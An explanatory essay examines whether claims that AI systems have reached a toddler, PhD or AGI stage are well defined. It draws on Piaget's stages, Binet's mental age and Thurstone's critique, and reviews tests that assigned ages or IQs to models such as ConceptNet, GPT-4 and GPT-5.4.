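# Can Intelligence Be Defined Precisely Enough to Say What Stage an AI System Has Reached?

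## Claims about how far AI has developed, and what they leave undefined

People who build, sell and study artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its progress by comparing it with a growing person. They might say that one system has the intelligence of a toddler, a later one that of a high-school student, and a still later one that of a person with a doctorate. They usually put artificial general intelligence (AGI) near the top of the scale. AGI roughly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, although the term has many competing definitions. A stage claim is a statement that an AI system has reached a named point on such a scale. Whether a stage claim is true depends on what the speaker means by intelligence, which speakers rarely explain.

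Most of the systems these claims describe are language models. A language model is a trained program made up of a very large set of numbers, which a computer has adjusted using an enormous amount of text until the program is good at predicting the next word. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, numbers the generations of its main series. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

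### School ages for language models

On 8 June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth's engineering school. Digital Trends quoted her describing GPT-3 as "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and GPT-4 as "more like smart high-schooler intelligence". She expected PhD intelligence "for specific tasks" within the next couple of years. When the interviewer asked for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

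The school's own report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), kept the words "for specific tasks", but a post on X that shared the clip dropped them and announced a next generation that "will be PhD-level". The omission changes the claim, because a system can far outperform any PhD at one specific task without having PhD-level intelligence, as a pocket calculator does. In *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, published in the campus newspaper, Dartmouth student Will Elliott (2024) asked what reaching "PhD-level intelligence" would even mean, and wrote that it apparently meant a better score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions. People earn a PhD by spending years on new research, so even a perfect score would leave most of what the degree certifies untested.

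Taken literally, the toddler comparison both understates and overstates what GPT-3 could do. GPT-3 could write a page of passable English, which no two-year-old can do. But it couldn't climb stairs or find a toy under a blanket, as a two-year-old can, because it took in and produced only text. Murati presumably didn't mean the comparison literally. She introduced it as a remark about the "trajectory of improvement", and the charitable reading is that she was talking about speed. But measuring speed also requires a scale. Going from toddler to high-schooler in three years is much faster than going from ten-year-old to high-schooler in the same time, and only a test could settle where GPT-3 had started.

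Other people have put the same generations of software somewhere else entirely.

| Speaker | Date | Model | Level given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas (Google) and Peter Norvig (Stanford) | 2023 | The language models of that year | AGI |
| Mira Murati (OpenAI) | June 2024 | GPT-3 | Toddler |
| Mira Murati (OpenAI) | June 2024 | GPT-4 | Smart high-schooler |
| OpenAI, on its launch page | August 2025 | GPT-5 | Expert |
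| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AGI |
| Toby Walsh (University of New South Wales) | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Expects it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do |

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the software that Murati compared to a bright teenager belongs to the generation in which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig saw general intelligence. All three could agree about what those models could do, because Murati was ranking quality while the other two were pointing to range. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, and that Agüera y Arcas takes "general" to mean this breadth, regardless of how well a system does each thing. On that view, the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate. A single scale running from toddler through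 PhD to AGI therefore mixes up quality and range.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He presented this as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On a media call at the launch, he said "For me personally, I do think we're there" and that AGI had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" for OpenAI, according to Android Authority. OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. Earlier in the year, R&D World had quoted Brockman putting himself at "70 to 80% there", although nobody had measured how far away AGI was.

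Brockman came closest to a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the real question was whether a system operates as one would expect of a real AI, one that can learn from its user and adapt to that user's needs. This definition is circular because it relies on what people already expect of "a real AI", though learning and adapting could at least be tested. He also predicted that OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere between the previous model and the next one. Researchers could check this prediction by polling people, but the poll would measure where the public sets the threshold, which could change even if the system did not.

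Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Huang promised more hardware in the same post. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but the claim is hard to assess because Huang didn't say what the term meant. Months earlier, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, and had given a working definition of it as an AI agent that creates an app which goes viral, is worth a billion dollars for a while, and then fades. Huang conceded that the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia were zero.

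The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the September post within hours, writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests for humanlike conversation, to a list of ten demanding tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The Society found no direct result for Astra on several of the proposed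 dimensions, and for the imitation game it could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The Society also identified an easy mistake, which is to credit one system with the work of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model came up with the argument and Astra only formalized and checked it, so the solution supports the claim about Astra less than it first appeared to. A claim about what stage AI has reached has to name a system and count only the abilities of that system.

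OpenAI had what it needed to make a claim that others could check. Its charter ties AGI to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and the company has built a benchmark of such work, GDPval. The launch materials contained no GDPval score, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said in the same conversation that it was "sort of" here. If the term is irrelevant, it is hard to tell what he meant by the second remark.

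### Where the term came from, and the older comparison with a child

AGI began as a researchers' term, and its early users did not agree on its meaning either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and is one of Burnell's co-authors, independently coined the phrase as a title for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. That book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and published in 2007, described AGI as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can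 learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers created it.

Gubrud's definition compares machines with humans, while the 2007 definition does not. A machine with flexible but modest abilities, well short of a person's, might therefore count under the later definition but could not under the earlier one. Goertzel has been consistent in not treating human ability as the standard. "The human level is an arbitrary point", he told Musser, who reports that the early AGI researchers fully expected machines to pass it and continue improving. In the 1990s, when funding and confidence in AI were low, a small group used the term to urge the field to aim at thinking machines again. That purpose did not require a cut-off, but the lack of one becomes a problem when somebody claims that AGI has been achieved.

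The comparison with a child is older still. In 1950 Turing published a paper on whether machines can think. Brockman read it when he was learning to program and described it in the Stratechery interview. Turing thought the question was too poorly defined to answer, so he replaced it with a test that treats a machine as intelligent if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human being. He then asked how anyone could build such a machine, since no programmer could write down all the rules of conversation. He suggested building a "child machine" that knows little but can learn, and teaching it with rewards and punishments.

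Turing used the child to describe a way of building a machine, while Murati used the toddler to describe how capable an existing machine was. Turing's proposal has held up in that language models do learn, and nobody writes their rules by hand. But it doesn't imply that a machine will pass through the abilities of a four-year-old, a nine-year-old and a fifteen-year-old as it learns, or that anyone could assign it an age partway through.

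Claims about what stage AI has reached have more need of the other half of Turing's paper, the conversation test. The test is an operational definition, which means it specifies a procedure for deciding whether, or how far, a term applies. But the procedure may miss what people cared about. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Murati and Huang might all accept that a current model can pass for human in a chat and still disagree about everything else.

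Researchers now usually assess AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They run the model inside a harness, the software that controls its instructions, memory and tools, and the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use. They admit that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

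### Five conditions for a stage claim

OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this phrase leaves open which humans are meant, what the systems are smarter at, in which environments, and with what tools and memory. The same questions apply to the comparisons with a toddler and a PhD. Together with the cases above, they give five conditions that a claim about an AI system's stage must meet before it can be true or false.

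1. The definition must decide cases. Given the facts about a system, people who accept the definition should be able to agree on whether the label applies, outside some narrow band of doubtful cases. Huang's September post fails here, and Huang's billion-dollar app would pass.

2. The test must measure the same thing in machines as in people. A sixteen-year-old who passes a chemistry exam can usually do a good deal of chemistry that the exam left out, and teachers rely on that. A model may pass because its training text contained the questions and the answers, and then the mark has none of its usual implications. For this reason Burnell and colleagues want private test questions, and human comparison groups who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine.

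3. The abilities must rise together closely enough for one label to cover them. Brockman himself has described current technology as "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks and still struggling with some very basic ones. If the gaps are wide, any single school year will be badly wrong about most of the system's abilities, and an average of them will describe none.

4. The stages must come in a fixed order. Calling a system a high-schooler implies that it has already been through the toddler's stage and the ten-year-old's, and has kept what it gained there. Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old goes straight at this assumption. A system that helps to improve a theorem about prime numbers and fails at something a child finds trivial would not be ahead of schedule on the human path; it would be on some other path. A bare claim of AGI, with no lower rungs named, leans on this condition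 much less than the school ages do.

5. The boundary must have a stated reason. Somebody has to explain why the label begins at this point and not a little lower or higher. Huang's app is easy to check and hard to defend, since it is unclear why the sum should be a billion dollars or why the product should be an app. Johnson asks OpenAI much the same thing, namely why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all. Goertzel's remark that the human level is arbitrary does not rule it out as a boundary. An employer has good reason to care where machines overtake people at a job, and a regulator has good reason to care where they become dangerous, but those are two reasons, and they may well put the line in two different places.

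## What a developmental stage and a mental age are in psychology

Two of the conditions just listed, that abilities rise together and that stages come in a fixed order, began as claims about children. Psychologists have mainly described how far a child's mind has developed either by naming the stage the child is in or by giving a mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well on a test. The idea of stages comes from a theory of how thinking changes, and mental age comes from a practical problem in French schools.

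### Piaget's four stages

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who spent decades watching and questioning children, divided the development of their thinking into four periods. The ages below are those usually given, as in the University of Saskatchewan's *Piaget's Theory of Cognitive Development*.

| Stage | Ages | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | 0 to 2 | The child knows the world through senses and actions, and learns that a hidden object still exists |
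| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | The child uses words and images to stand for things, but does not yet reason logically |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 11 | The child reasons logically about concrete events, and does arithmetic |
| Formal operational | From 11 | The child reasons about abstract and hypothetical matters |

In Piaget's theory, an operation is a mental action that a child can also reverse. His best-known test for it concerns conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. *Cognitive Development* (Gelman, 1978) describes a version in which a child sees ten red checkers lined up against ten blue ones. The experimenter then spreads one row out and asks whether the rows still have the same number. Children under six usually answer that the longer row has more. An older child can imagine pushing the row back together and knows that the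 number hasn't changed.

Piaget required more of a developmental stage than a named band on a growth curve, which would be as arbitrary as a children's clothing size. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) quotes him denying that his stages were "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker". The stages had to come in the same order everywhere, although children in New Guinea might grasp a piece of geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva. Each stage also had to bring a change in kind. Penn State teaching material compares this sort of development to the life cycle of a ladybug, as opposed to the steady growth of a maple tree. Finally, the abilities of a stage had to form an organised whole, with one set of mental operations behind all of them.

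That last property would make a stage label informative. If one organisation underlies everything a seven-year-old does, a psychologist who has watched the child with the checkers can predict how the child will sort flowers or order sticks by length.

### Conservation arrives in instalments

Piaget's own observations already conflicted with the idea that abilities of the same stage appear together. *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983) reports that, by Piaget's account, children do not conserve number before the age of six or seven, mass before eight, or weight before ten, and conserve volume even later. Piaget called such a gap between abilities of the same stage a horizontal *décalage*, French for an offset.

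The tests for mass and weight can use the same ball of clay. The experimenter rolls it into a sausage and asks whether there is still as much clay, or whether it still weighs as much. The same reasoning answers both questions, since nobody added or removed any clay. Yet a typical nine-year-old accepts this argument for the amount of clay and rejects it for the weight. Brainerd suggests that children pass the weight test later partly because it also requires them to know how a pan balance works. If so, success depends more on knowledge specific to the task and less on a general organisation of thought.

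Other pairs of abilities are no more closely linked. Gelman and Baillargeon found that most studies comparing children's skill at classifying, ordering and conserving had not found high correlations. In one classification task, a child sees a bouquet of six roses and four tulips and has to say whether it contains more roses or more flowers. Most children conserve number by six or seven but do not truly understand the flower problem until nine or ten. Piaget's account predicts no such gap, because he argued that children build their idea of number partly out of their grasp of classes. The order can also vary from child to child. Of the 38 children Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues followed over time, 13 solved a problem of the flower type before they conserved amount, 12 solved it afterwards, and 13 mastered both at the same point.

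Gelman and Baillargeon did not think the low correlations refuted Piaget, who had never really claimed that all the abilities of a stage emerge together and had reported many of the gaps between them himself. But a theory that allows for these gaps is less useful for diagnosis, because if the tasks are not interchangeable, no single task can establish which stage a child has reached.

### What the critics left standing

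In 1971 the American psychologist John Flavell separated several ideas that the word "stage" had combined. He accepted that going from one stage to the next entails qualitative change (van der Maas, 1992), but he was much less sure of the other ideas. He argued that the skills that define a stage develop gradually, that many of them mature only after the stage has nominally ended, and that skills from the same stage often appear one after another instead of together.

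Brainerd went further and doubted that even a perfectly fixed order would be evidence for stages. Every child learns to add before learning to multiply because multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, not because the brain follows a hidden timetable. Many of Piaget's sequences have this form. A child must be able to match the items in two rows before understanding that they still match after being rearranged. The order in such sequences follows from how the researchers defined the tasks.

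Brainerd also warned against using a stage as an explanation. If a mother asks why her baby sucks his thumb, telling her that he is in the oral stage only restates what she saw, unless the stage can be detected other than by watching what babies do with their mouths. Biologists can avoid this problem with salamander embryos, whose stages of movement correspond to events in the nervous system that can be measured separately. Piaget had no such separate measurement. Brainerd thought Piaget's stages would still have had some support if the abilities of each stage arrived in a burst, with a quiet period before the next, because a burst suggests a common cause. The data showed smooth growth, with some concrete-operational skills present years early and others still missing at age eleven.

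Piaget's defenders can reply that a stage describes competence, or what a child's mind can do in principle, while performance on a given day also depends on memory, attention and the wording of the question. They have a point, because the standard tests can understate what a child can do. Koslowski gave three- and four-year-olds the standard task of putting ten sticks in order of length, and many did so badly that by Piaget's criteria they had no ability to order things. Of these children, 75% could order four sticks, and all could move a misplaced stick to its correct position.

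This defence can explain why a child who has reached a stage still fails some of its tasks, since the child may forget something or be confused by the question. But as Brainerd points out, it can't explain why a child succeeds at tasks that supposedly need the mental structures of a later stage. Koslowski's children did succeed early, so her result counts against the stage boundary more than it supports it. Defenders could move the boundary down to age three, but they would then need another way to describe the large change in thinking that Piaget placed at about seven.

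Gelman and Baillargeon concluded that there was little evidence for major stages of Piaget's type, though they left room for stages within a single domain such as number. Flavell (1982) was more hopeful. He suggested that children's limited capacity for processing information restricts how uneven their abilities can be, and that development might look more stage-like if psychologists knew where to look. Most psychologists have since stopped looking for such stages. Morris and Thompson (2016) list the fixed series of stages among the persistent myths about child development. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, report that even theorists in Piaget's tradition have largely given up the idea of fixed stages, but that research still generally supports the weaker claim that children build complex abilities on simpler ones.

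### How Binet and Simon gave children a mental age

Mental age does not depend on a theory of stages. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wanted to tell whether a child was developing normally or had fallen behind. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) states this purpose at the start. For their 1908 scale, they tried short tasks on children of different ages and assigned each task to the age at which most children could do it.

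*Development of Intelligence* (1916), the English translation of Binet and Simon's work, shows how they matched tasks to ages. One task was to put two cardboard triangles together to make a rectangle. Only a third of four-year-olds managed it, and hardly one five-year-old in twelve failed, so it became a test for age five. Binet and Simon had first tried a ten-piece puzzle, but they dropped it because a lucky start made the rest easy and success was sometimes quite independent of age. To stay on the scale, a task had to separate younger children from older ones, whatever else it might measure.

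To score a child, the examiner found the highest age whose tests the child passed with at most one failure, and added a year for every five tests passed above that level. The result is the child's mental age. A mental age of six means that the child did as well on these tasks as the average six-year-old among children like those Binet and Simon had tested. According to Macmillan's *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*, the Paris questions and age norms worked poorly when Lewis Terman of Stanford University tried them on Californian schoolchildren, and he had to establish new norms. The same answers could therefore give a child a different mental age in California than in Paris.

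Being two years behind is much more serious at four than at twelve. The German psychologist William Stern therefore divided mental age by actual age instead of subtracting one from the other, and later testers multiplied the result by 100 to remove the decimals:

IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

An eight-year-old with a mental age of six has a quotient of 6 ÷ 8 × 100 = 75. The same two-year lag gives 50 at age four and 83 at age twelve. In *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, Stern describes the quotient as a kind of intellectual constant, independent of the changes in performance that come with age.

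### Thurstone's two mental ages

The quotient is only as clear as the definition of mental age it uses, and Thurstone's *The Mental Age Concept* (1926) showed that testers were using two definitions, which give different mental ages for the same score. The more common one is the age at which that score is the average. The other is the average age of the people who get that score.

Suppose that nine children take a test, with these invented results:

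| Age | Scores of the three children | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 30, 40, 50 | 40 |

The eight-year-old who scored 20 has a mental age of six in the first sense, because 20 is the average score at age six, and therefore an IQ of 75. In the second sense, the same child has a mental age of seven and an IQ of 88, because the children who scored 20 are one six-year-old and one eight-year-old, whose average age is seven. The difference reverses at the upper end, where a score of 40 means a mental age of ten in the first sense and nine in the second.

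The discrepancy arises because age and score do not correlate perfectly. Thurstone compared it to the chart on a drugstore scale, which lists the average weight for each height. Reading the chart backwards does not give the average height of people who weigh 150 pounds, because that average is taken over a different group of people. The second sense has a further weakness because it depends on whom the tester happened to include. If three four-year-olds join the group and score 0, 10 and 20, the average age of those scoring 20 falls from seven to six, although none of the original children has changed.

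A tester could use the first definition for children, but it fails for adults. Average scores on such tests stop rising at some point in the teens. If they stop at sixteen, the average forty-year-old scores the same as the average sixteen-year-old, and that one score has every mental age from sixteen to forty. Testers avoided this by declaring the average performance at sixteen or eighteen to be the adult level. But then no score corresponds to a mental age of thirty, and an ordinary forty-year-old has an IQ of 16 ÷ 40 × 100 = 40 unless the tester also treats him as sixteen. Thurstone recalled that the journalist Walter Lippmann ridiculed the claim, based on Army tests, that American adults had an average mental age of twelve or thirteen. Lippmann pointed out that the Army results were as valid a basis for age norms as the few hundred tests of schoolchildren behind the existing norms.

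Thurstone proposed dropping both mental age and the quotient, and instead reporting where a person stands among people of the same age. An eight-year-old at the 70th percentile has done better than 70% of eight-year-olds. The method works equally well for forty-year-olds, and it still allows comparisons across ages, since the same child might stand at the 50th percentile among ten-year-olds. Modern intelligence tests follow this approach. The result is still called an IQ, but calculating it no longer involves dividing by an age. On the widely used Wechsler scales, the average for each age group is 100, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 15 points. A score of 115 therefore puts a person ahead of about 84% of their age group.

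### Whether equal mental ages mean similar minds

Binet and Simon noticed that children at the same level could answer differently. A normal young child who is shown a picture of people with a cart names two or three things. A boy of ten and a half, whom they placed at the level of a seven-year-old, named an old man, a child, a flood, water, a carriage, a basket, a brush, a pail, two wheels and a carpet. He was only listing things, as much younger children do, but he had lived longer and knew more words.

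Stern came to a similar view of the quotient he had invented. As Kovacs and Pléh (2023) recount in *William Stern*, he pointed out that two people with the same IQ usually have very different profiles of ability, and by 1938 he was calling the quotient a "first crude approximation" to a person's mental level. For example, a child who is strong on words and weak on puzzles can get the same total score as one with the opposite strengths, and both then receive the same mental age.

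If vocabulary, puzzle-solving and other abilities always grew in step, equal totals would imply similar minds, because the total would determine each part. In people, these abilities do grow together to some extent. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, which is the pattern behind what psychologists call the general factor, so a mental age of eight supports a rough guess about abilities the examiner never tested. That guess relies on how abilities go together in the population that supplied the norms, so it is less reliable for anyone who developed differently, as the boy with the long list had.

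## Tests that gave AI systems a human age

Since 2014, several research groups have tested AI systems in similar ways and reported an age or an IQ. Most also published the separate scores that make up the total. These help show whether we can guess the same things from a machine's total as from a child's.

### A database with the verbal IQ of a four-year-old

Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) ran one of the oldest of these tests, and one of the more careful. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, they gave the verbal part of a Wechsler IQ test for preschool children to ConceptNet 4. ConceptNet was a database of everyday facts, such as "a fawn is a deer", rather than a language model. Researchers at MIT had collected the facts from web users, and the system included a program that estimated which other statements were likely to be true.

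The verbal part has five subtests. The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers made up the examples here. The average child of a given age scores 10 on each subtest, and the standard deviation is 3.

| Subtest | Example | ConceptNet's score, by the norms for age four |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ... | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
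| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

To turn these scores into an IQ, the researchers had to assume an age for ConceptNet, and they tried several. If it was four, its verbal IQ was 100, which is average. If it was five, its IQ was 88, and if it was seven, 72. Calling ConceptNet "average for a four-year-old" therefore gives it a mental age of four.

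ConceptNet's scores varied widely across the five subtests. An examiner needs only three of them to calculate a verbal IQ, and has some choice about which. ConceptNet beat 79% of four-year-olds when its three best subtests were used, and 21% when its three worst were used. Its score was also unstable in a way that a child's would not be. An earlier release of the software, with about 5% fewer concepts, had scored 19 on Similarities instead of 13, a difference of two standard deviations.

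ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. The researchers asked it to name an animal that has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat. Its five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old might well make the mistake of saying "tiger" but would be unlikely to answer "farm".

Ohlsson and colleagues rightly concluded that the large differences between subtests strongly suggest the result does not show ConceptNet to have a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They recommended the test only as an objective way to evaluate and compare AI systems.

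*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) describes a test with 15 subtests that the researchers designed and gave in 2014 to 50 search engines and to people aged 6, 12 and 18. The 6-year-olds scored 55.5, the 12-year-olds 84.5 and the 18-year-olds 97. Google scored 26.5 that year and 47.28 in 2016, still below the 6-year-olds.

The total is a weighted sum, so it depends on which abilities the researchers include and how much weight they give each one. Sample questions in *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) include calculating 356 × 4 − 213 and naming the three types of human blood vessel. A search engine could help with both in 2016, and few six-year-olds could answer either, so Google must have lost its points elsewhere, perhaps on tasks such as making up a story. In 2017 the team revised the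 weights and added abilities such as moving to a given place and changing the physical world. A search engine would probably have fallen further behind the children on the new scale, even if its abilities had stayed the same.

### GPT-4 at twenty

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is based on Piaget's stages instead of an IQ test. More than 20 people helped write its 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities, from object constancy in the first stage to planning in the fourth. The researchers then converted scores into ages in three steps.

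First they corrected for guessing. On a question with *k* options, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as −1/(*k* − 1), so someone who guesses at random averages zero. Then they gave a shorter questionnaire to people aged 6 to 20 and kept the 141 questionnaires that had taken a plausible length of time. Finally they used 80% of these to fit a formula that predicts a person's age from the average score on each stage:

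age = *b* + *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + *w*₃*A*₃ + *w*₄*A*₄

*A*₁ to *A*₄ are the four stage scores, and the constant *b* and the weights come from the fit. The fitted weights were in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. The predicted ages for the remaining 20%, about 28 people, were in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to the scores of language models.

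| | Object constancy | Deduction | Planning | Age from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B (Meta) | −4.0 | −0.8 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B (Meta) | 52.1 | 15.2 | 20.6 | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 92.0 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 99.4 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
| Adult humans | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 21.5 |

Infants acquire object constancy, the knowledge that a ball is still on the table after somebody covers it with a cloth. The 50 questions on it had two options each, so OPT's score of −4.0 means it got 24 right, about as many as it would by guessing. Yet the formula gave OPT an age of six and a half, partly because it did much better on questions like what colour snow is. The formula returns an age for any four scores, even a set unlike any child's. The age can also fall outside the range of the people whose data the formula was based on, as did the 4.8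 for the smallest version of OPT.

OPT was a weak model that only continued text, so it may well have failed because it couldn't follow the question, rather than because it lacked the idea that objects persist. If so, the questions measured how well it handled text, and the age it was given describes that ability.

GPT-4 matched adults at deduction but was far behind them at planning, even though both abilities belong to Piaget's last stage and adults are nearly perfect at both. Calling it a twenty-year-old would therefore mislead anyone who wanted to use it to organise a trip. GPT-3.5 supposedly had the mind of a sixteen-year-old, but it planned only slightly better than chance.

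Some evidence supports the other side. The models' scores generally fell from the early stages to the later ones, as Piaget's theory predicts. Wang and colleagues also tried to show that the later abilities depend on the earlier ones. When they told GPT-3.5 that it had not yet developed an early ability, such as a sense of empathy, its scores on later abilities fell. This second result is weak evidence, because a model given such an instruction may simply play the part of someone who answers badly.

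### Whether machines are weakest at what children learn first

The order changed when researchers used pictures and videos instead of text. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 230 models that accept images as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions on 12 abilities and assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages. For instance, to test whether a model knows that objects still exist when hidden, they showed a video of a ball under one of several cups, shuffled the cups and asked where the ball was.

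Their headline finding is that models do worse on the abilities that children acquire early than on those they acquire late. Averaging the published scores within each stage gives a more mixed picture:

| Percentage correct | Sensorimotor (5 abilities) | Concrete operational (4) | Formal operational (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| OpenAI o1 | 70 | 71 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 57 | 87 |
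| QVQ-72B-Preview | 70 | 67 | 58 |

The first two models fit the claim in that they did best at the last stage, about as well as people. But GPT-4o did worst at the middle stage, not the earliest, largely because it scored only 43% on seeing a scene from another person's position, where people scored 92%. QVQ showed the reverse pattern, scoring 83% on seeing from another's position and 31% on working out what somebody wants, which the researchers count as a late ability.

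The result also depends on which stage they assign to each ability. They class tool use as formal operational, the top stage, and the best models scored 98% or more on it. But a toddler who drags a stool over to reach a shelf is also using a tool, so it is debatable whether tool use belongs in that stage.

Still, the weaknesses at the early end look real. As models grew larger, scores on seven of the nine early and middle abilities improved significantly less than scores on the late ones, and scores on taking another's position fell. Li and colleagues also altered 45 of the questions, keeping the wording but reversing the right answer. A person who understands a scene gets both versions right. Hardly any model did equally well on both, and GPT-4o was among those that did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions.

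Some of the deficit may be in performance rather than competence, a distinction Piaget's defenders used for children. Accuracy rose by more than six percentage points when the researchers put a short description of the relevant concept before the question. A model with no grasp of the concept would presumably have gained less.

Two benchmarks from January 2026 suggest that AI models do poorly on visual tasks that young children can do. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 basic visual questions of a kind that children aged 3 to 12 can solve, and reports that models that do well at much harder reasoning are consistently weak on them. *KidVis* (2026) compares 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds, who averaged 95 out of 100, but it tested only three children, too few to set a norm.

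Early abilities most likely came out strong in CogLM and weak here because CogLM asked about them in words. Web text has many statements about what happens to covered balls, but a model has to follow a moving cup to find the ball under it. If this explanation is right, the important division is between language and sight rather than between early and late abilities, and early abilities score low here because so many of them involve seeing.

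In May 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent can behave like a child of a given age, for example when it works as a tutor (*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*). They built ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler test for schoolchildren, which agents completed in a web browser, and told each agent to act as a 7-, 10-, 13- or 16-year-old. The agents mostly did their best whatever age they were given. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points when told to act as a 7-year-old and 52% as a 16-year-old.

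Shen and colleagues compared those results with the norms for each age. On the usual IQ scale, GPT-5.4 comes out like this:

| GPT-5.4 | Told to act 7 | Told to act 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal ability | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | 70 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |
| Total IQ | 131 | 103 |

The total in the right-hand column is typical of a sixteen-year-old, but two of the four parts are far above the average for that age and two are far below it. A teacher who knew only the total would badly misjudge all four.

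These figures may be inaccurate because the researchers redesigned the tasks for a browser but scored them with norms from the clinical test. An agent loses points for seeing the page poorly or clicking slowly, as well as for poor reasoning. But only a very large error could explain most of the gap between 52 and 167.

The researchers also got the total score to rise with age by giving the agents detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, which they had derived partly from recordings of real children and teenagers. With these limits, GPT-5.4's share of the points rose from 41% in the youngest age band to 50% in the oldest. Its memory scores stayed almost perfect throughout, so even the version playing a seven-year-old could recall far more than a real seven-year-old can.

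### Sam and the bag of popcorn

The best-known dispute about the age of a language model concerns false beliefs. In the classic test, a child hears about someone who puts an object in one place and leaves the room. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Children begin to get this right at about four, when they understand that a person can believe something untrue. This understanding is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want.

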